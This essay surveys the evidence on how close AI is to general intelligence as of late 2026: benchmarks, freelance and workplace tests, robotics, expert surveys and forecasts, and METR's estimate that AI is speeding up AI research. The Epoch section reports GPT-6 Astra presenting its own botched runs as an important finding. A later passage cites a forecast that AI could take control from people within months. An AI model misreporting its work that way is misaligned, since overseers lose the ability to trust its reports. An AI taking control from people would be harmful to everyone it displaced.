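Slay the Spire, a computer card game, adds chance and much longer play. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models were presumably trained on a lot of advice about it. Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest setting of the 2026 sequel, which is easier than the original's hardest setting and where the best human players win about 95%.

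Improving from one game to the next is a different skill from working out a single game. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, and showed little evidence of learning from experience. That fits their difficulties with continual learning. However, GPT-5.6 scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3 that same month, so the result may already be out of date.

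### Paid work on a computer

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a model could replace a worker. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The professionals who did these projects took a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

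When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. The figures differ slightly because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The 16.1% corresponds to 35 of those 218, and the 15.8% to 38 of all 240.

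The developers also improved the setup between rounds. Each agent in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Some of the increase from 2.5% therefore comes from the setup rather than the models. This matters little for judging how much work AI can do, but it means the increase overstates how fast the models themselves are improving.

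Models do no worse on the projects that take people longer, and if anything do slightly better. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's time horizons work for software because software tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, but there seems to be no equivalent measure for remote work in general.

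The failures are often hard to see at first glance. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found, because it couldn't operate the design software well enough to find such problems. Any test of open-ended work that relies on an AI judge may have the same flaw, which would grow as models got better at producing work that looks finished.

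Epoch AI has run a smaller but more realistic test on newer models. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get, and allowed one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Hong repeated the test in November with the two newest leading models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

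The mistakes in October were mostly errors of judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A competent research assistant might also allow too few tokens, but would probably look into the missing answers before writing them up.

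The 65% also understates progress in one way. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks that AI can already do well, the average score on the rest can stay at 65% even as AI does more of the job.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found a similar pattern in the newest Claude. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a site covering all 35 major works on the reading list, which he thinks would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model identified none of the problems itself, though each took minutes to fix once he pointed it out. He calls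 the result "almost" AGI, using a definition restricted to intellectual tasks on a computer.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests would not show that AI could take over whole professions. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want, and deal with builders who misread the plans.

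The choice of tasks can also change which model looks best. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but found it poor at software engineering. They picked fields where they expected AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, and left out government and real estate. Their results therefore can't show what share of human work AI can do, though they may be very useful to a company choosing a model.

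How results are counted matters as much. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Fable 5, completed only 3% of a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks with no faults. Its work could still be similar to work that meets two-thirds of Epoch's requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with an independent probability of 70%, it meets 70% of them on average but all ten only 2.8% of the time. Raising that probability to 95% would raise the share of perfect results to 60%. An employer who needs work that meets every requirement might therefore see almost no benefit for years before the benefit grows quickly.

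Some tests are simply bad. In October, Epoch reviewed four benchmarks closely enough to reach a verdict and judged three of them flawed.

### Ten abilities

To avoid an arbitrary choice of tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues based *A Definition of AGI* on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of cognitive abilities, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. They score a model out of ten on each ability by comparing it with a well-educated adult.

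| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, such as remembering next week what a colleague said today, because they kept nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long context as a workaround that hides this gap, much as searching the web can hide a tendency to invent facts. The four points for retrieval are for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a brick, and the models got none for avoiding invented facts.

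GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't raise that score, because the measure's standard is a well-educated adult, who couldn't prove it either. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the 7 for reasoning about new problems would now be higher. Vision has probably improved too, because models now control ordinary software by looking at the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill. But a model with full marks for everything except storing memories would still get only 90.

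*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* later rescored GPT-5 with a method that penalises uneven abilities, which lowered its score from 57% to 24%. Which score is better depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Good notes, for instance, only partly make up for having no lasting memory. Neither score is a reason to expect steady progress, because nothing suggests that the remaining points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones.

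### Robots in factories and homes

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in factories in 2024, but most of them repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance. General-purpose robots are much rarer. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts onto a fixture for welding. The robots did useful work, but they performed only one task, in a place arranged for it.

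In the same month, Physical Intelligence, the company whose robots had tidied unfamiliar kitchens, described a newer system, π\*0.6, that also learned from its own successes and failures. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Practice more than doubled its hourly output on the hardest tasks.

Housework requires a much wider range of skills. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested 50 chores in a realistic simulator and provided 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. Driving has gone much better. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, and the company estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. However, they operate only in certain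 cities and have far more sensors than a human driver.

These robot results are good evidence that physical skill was far behind in late 2025. They are weaker evidence of how far behind it is now, because they are about a year old and language models improved greatly in that year.

### Checkable answers or the physical world

Since September, systems first trained to predict text have settled famous conjectures and learned new games in fewer moves than people need. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that predicting text cannot bring a system close to general AI. They don't show that predicting text is enough, since reward training, images and software tools also contributed.

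LeCun thinks the results are uneven because mathematics and programming are predictable and the physical world mostly isn't. Silver and Sutton might instead point out that a computer can check the answers in those two fields, which makes them suitable for training with rewards. These explanations imply different failures, though people often confuse them.

| | A program can check the result | Someone has to judge the result |
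|---|---|---|
| On a computer | Proofs and unfamiliar games: often better than people | Research plans, graphics, freelance projects: usually below professional standard |
| In the physical world | Simulated chores: poor in late 2025 | Tidying a stranger's home: unreliable in late 2025 |

The top row favours the explanation based on checking. Epoch's crowded chart and misread experiment had nothing to do with physics, and a poor understanding of the physical world can't explain why a model that proves theorems writes a dull course on poetry. It might explain some failures on the Remote Labor Index, such as the misshapen bathroom, since designing a room requires knowing how objects fit into it.

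The results on simulated chores support LeCun's case. The best system did badly even though a program scored the chores automatically, so having checkable results was not enough. But the teams in that contest were small and had little computing power compared with OpenAI or Google. ARC-AGI-3 also looked like a fundamental barrier while the best score was under 1%. LeCun's case would be much stronger if a leading company put as much effort into simulated housework as into mathematics and still scored 26%.

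Neither explanation accounts for everything. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in math and behind it in software engineering, although computers can check much of the work in both fields. What a company chooses to train for evidently matters too.

### Whether handling objects is cognitive work

Robots are relevant to general AI even if general AI means only the full range of cognitive work. Chen and his colleagues rightly argued, using Stephen Hawking as an example, that intelligence doesn't require a capable body. But a person can control a robot from another room, using only a screen and a pair of hand controls. If the person can clear a table this way and an AI controlling the same robot can't, the difference must be in perception, prediction or control, and at least the first two are cognitive on most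 definitions.

Remote control also shows that much of the problem is mechanical. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have employees guide it remotely through chores it couldn't do alone. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one, a person controlled it throughout, and it still took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Better AI would not have made the robot perform much better than it did under human control.

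The relevant gap for general AI is between a human operator and an AI controlling the same machine. Researchers could measure it by having each operate the same robot in the same unfamiliar kitchen and counting the chores each finishes in an hour.

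## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Without measurements of that kind, estimates of the distance to general AI depend heavily on judgement. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers since the 2010s, and the resulting dates differ by decades. Enough time has passed to check many older predictions, including a well-known one by LeCun.

### What researchers have told surveys

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

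Respondents had to decide for themselves what "current approaches" meant, so the result isn't a clear verdict against language models, though people often quote it as one. Someone who thought neural networks were a dead end could reasonably have answered "unlikely", but so could someone who expected bigger pretraining runs to fall short and thought reward training might make up the difference. Of these two views, only the one about reward training has held up well since then.

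Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked people who have published at leading AI conferences when they expect machines to be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw an even chance of this. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes.

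| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task had hardly moved in six years. That date then moved 12 years closer in the single year in which ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, which it summarises as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

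*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that found an even chance by around 2040 to 2050 of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave later dates, but they weren't necessarily more pessimistic, because they were asked about a more capable machine.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed this year want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer from this when they expect general AI, since a person can worry about systems that fall well short of it.

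### How the question and the sample change the answer

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of more difficulties.

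Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked and how the answers are combined. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents named the year when the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the chance for fixed years. Asking about fixed years tends to produce later dates. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. If three people put even odds at 2035, 2045 and 2150, the median is 2045 but the mean is 2077. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) pools the task and occupation questions from 2023 and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That makes general AI seem much further off than "an even chance by 2047", although the data are the same.

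The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported a result from its monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and others, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 25%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

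Other questions leave respondents little room to disagree. OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine a discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey measures expectations, not whether AI has sped up discovery.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers from Asia put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 30 years away, and those from North America put them 74 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which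 the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies. A survey of mostly academics, like the AAAI panel's, would therefore probably give more cautious answers than one of OpenAI employees.

### The object on the pushed table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun argued on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that text contains too little information about the world to make a machine intelligent. His example was the obvious fact that an object on a table moves when you push the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it.

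The prediction failed in little more than a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, handled such questions easily, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024. GPT-4 could take pictures as input, but text-only models such as DeepSeek's R1 can answer these questions too.

LeCun was probably wrong about what people write, since many stories describe drinks on ships and luggage on trolleys. His more important mistake was to assume that a model can learn only what text explains. Othello-GPT's training data didn't explain the board either, but the model learned to represent it because that helped it predict moves.

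The best defence of LeCun's wider point starts from the fact that the object doesn't always move with the table. It stays in place on the tabletop only while friction can keep up with the push, which requires

$$a \le \mu g$$

where *a* is the table's acceleration, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ measures how well the two surfaces grip. If μ is 0.3, the object starts to slip once the table accelerates faster than about 2.9 m/s². A language model can explain this rule and do the sum. A robot moving a table with a full wine glass on it also has to judge the grip by looking, and notice when the glass begins to tip. No text gives the value of μ for that glass on that table.

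This defence may well be right about physical skill, and LeCun's recent examples, such as the splash from a dropped bottle, are of that kind. But accepting it means giving up much of his original claim. He had presented the table example as a simple fact that no amount of text could teach, and it turned out to be easy. His examples are therefore a less reliable guide to the limit of learning from text, even if there is one.

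### Other doubts and hopes that came due

Gary Marcus made a more testable list in 2022. He predicted that by 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
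- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI can nearly do the last item, since OpenAI had a Lean version of its local smoothing proof within a day, though doing this for "arbitrary" proofs is a high standard. The prediction about the cook still looks good, since robots in late 2025 couldn't reliably tidy a stranger's kitchen, let alone cook in it.

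Optimists have a long record of mistakes too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and the company it backed to develop the technology closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The cars could already handle most ordinary driving, but engineers had underestimated how hard it would be to handle the enormous number of rare situations.

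Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has since admitted he was wrong about the job. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. So far, AI has mostly made them more productive.

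In these examples, the sceptics were most wrong about facts and reasoning that can be written as text, while the optimists were most wrong about machines in the physical world and the automation of whole jobs. The sample is small and famous predictions aren't typical, but the pattern matches the uneven abilities of current systems.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that publicly grades its own predictions, provides a less selective record. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts for the following year. That is a respectable score for predictions that were meant to be uncertain, though it doesn't show whether the misses were too hopeful or too cautious.

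### Who underestimated recent progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most.

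| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
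| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median in the 2024 survey) | By November 2026 |

The forecast in the last row missed by the most. The survey question gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. A proof found with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

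Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. For instance, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but across the industry it wasn't. Todd thinks his own median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may have been too high, though he still expects the result to fall within his confidence interval. He and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

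Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow partly because he hedged. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, progress tends to multiply the score instead of adding to it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

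People who knew the field could extend a trend by a year fairly well, but predictions of what AI wouldn't do for decades failed badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was less accurate for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where it was 20 points too low. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, and the same forecasters might have looked too hopeful in a slower period.

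### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters used to disagree mainly about how many obstacles remained and how hard they were. Now even forecasters who agree on both can make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how much AI will help remove those obstacles.

Suppose forecasters agree that the missing pieces, such as continual learning and physical skill, would take 20 years of research at the pace of 2024. At twice that pace, general AI would be ten years away. If research starts at the 2024 pace but doubles its speed every year, the same work takes a little under four years. The forecast then depends much more on how quickly research speeds up than on the list of obstacles.

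The best evidence on that rate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

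The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

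METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the gain, but reinforcement learning might explain part of it. If Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, its scores would have started rising faster in late 2025 even without any help from AI. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed then. In 2027, the benefit of adopting a better training method should shrink as the company uses up the easy gains, while AI that does research should speed up the development of its successors. Both explanations could be true, since AI can help write the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

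Employees' impressions are not conclusive evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing. An experiment METR published in 2025 also showed that such impressions can be wrong. Experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

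Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. If coding takes half a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher finishes projects only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, code output couldn't more than double either. A much larger increase in code therefore suggests either that researchers are substituting code for other work or that much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

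AI will speed up progress on some obstacles more than others. An AI can test a new way of training a small language model in hours, but a robot learning to handle cups has to practice in real time, unless simulation becomes good enough to replace the practice. LeCun could therefore accept METR's estimate in full and still expect physical skill to take a long time.

Before METR's visit, forecasters already disagreed about how much research could speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the pace of progress would soon triple, fitting six years of recent progress into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

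### Current forecasts and their definitions

METR's assessment led some forecasters to move their dates abruptly. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had given less than a 4% chance, even in its most aggressive model, that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply such a speedup. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it adds 0.72, for a speedup of 1.72 times. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

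Other people have revised their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as next year.

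These forecasts are easy to misread without their definitions:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Even chance within the decade |
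| Yann LeCun | April 2026 | People are convinced that AI is "on a good path" to human intelligence | Within five years at the very best |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
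| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI might automate all white-collar work in 2028 and still be unable to repair a boiler. In that case, the 2023 survey's condition would not be met. Hassabis's definition includes the creativity of the greatest scientists, but a company could automate routine AI research without that level of creativity.

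The AI Futures Project's forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to replace a company's software engineers by mid-2028. Three months earlier, he had expected this in late 2029. By November the group expected AI to replace researchers, a harder step, before mid-2028. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but these dates could move back just as quickly if METR's estimate turns out to be too high.

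Forecasts about what companies will announce are much easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a 2025 prediction by the journalist Kevin Roose that at least one AI company would claim to have created general AI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came close to fulfilling that prediction, whether or not GPT-6 Astra is general AI.

### What experts can know about an unknown obstacle

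Experts can judge an obstacle they know about, such as forgetting, and report when a method starts to overcome it. Company staff are especially useful because they see models months before anyone else. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories include Pachocki and Kaplan, who disagree about how much prediction loss reveals. The warning is good evidence that company staff see no obvious obstacle immediately ahead, but it can't rule out one that would appear only once AI was doing most of the research.

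A forecaster can still add years to a forecast to allow for unknown trouble, but it is hard to know how many. Doubling the engineers' 2016 estimates for self-driving cars would have given a more accurate forecast. In mathematics, the researchers who answered in 2024 allowed about 30 years, nearly all of which turned out to be unnecessary.

Agreement among experts doesn't help much either, because a whole field can overlook the same thing. Disagreement is more informative, since it shows that the available evidence doesn't settle the question. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the forecasting panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The panelists differed this much even though they were well informed and the event was precisely defined.
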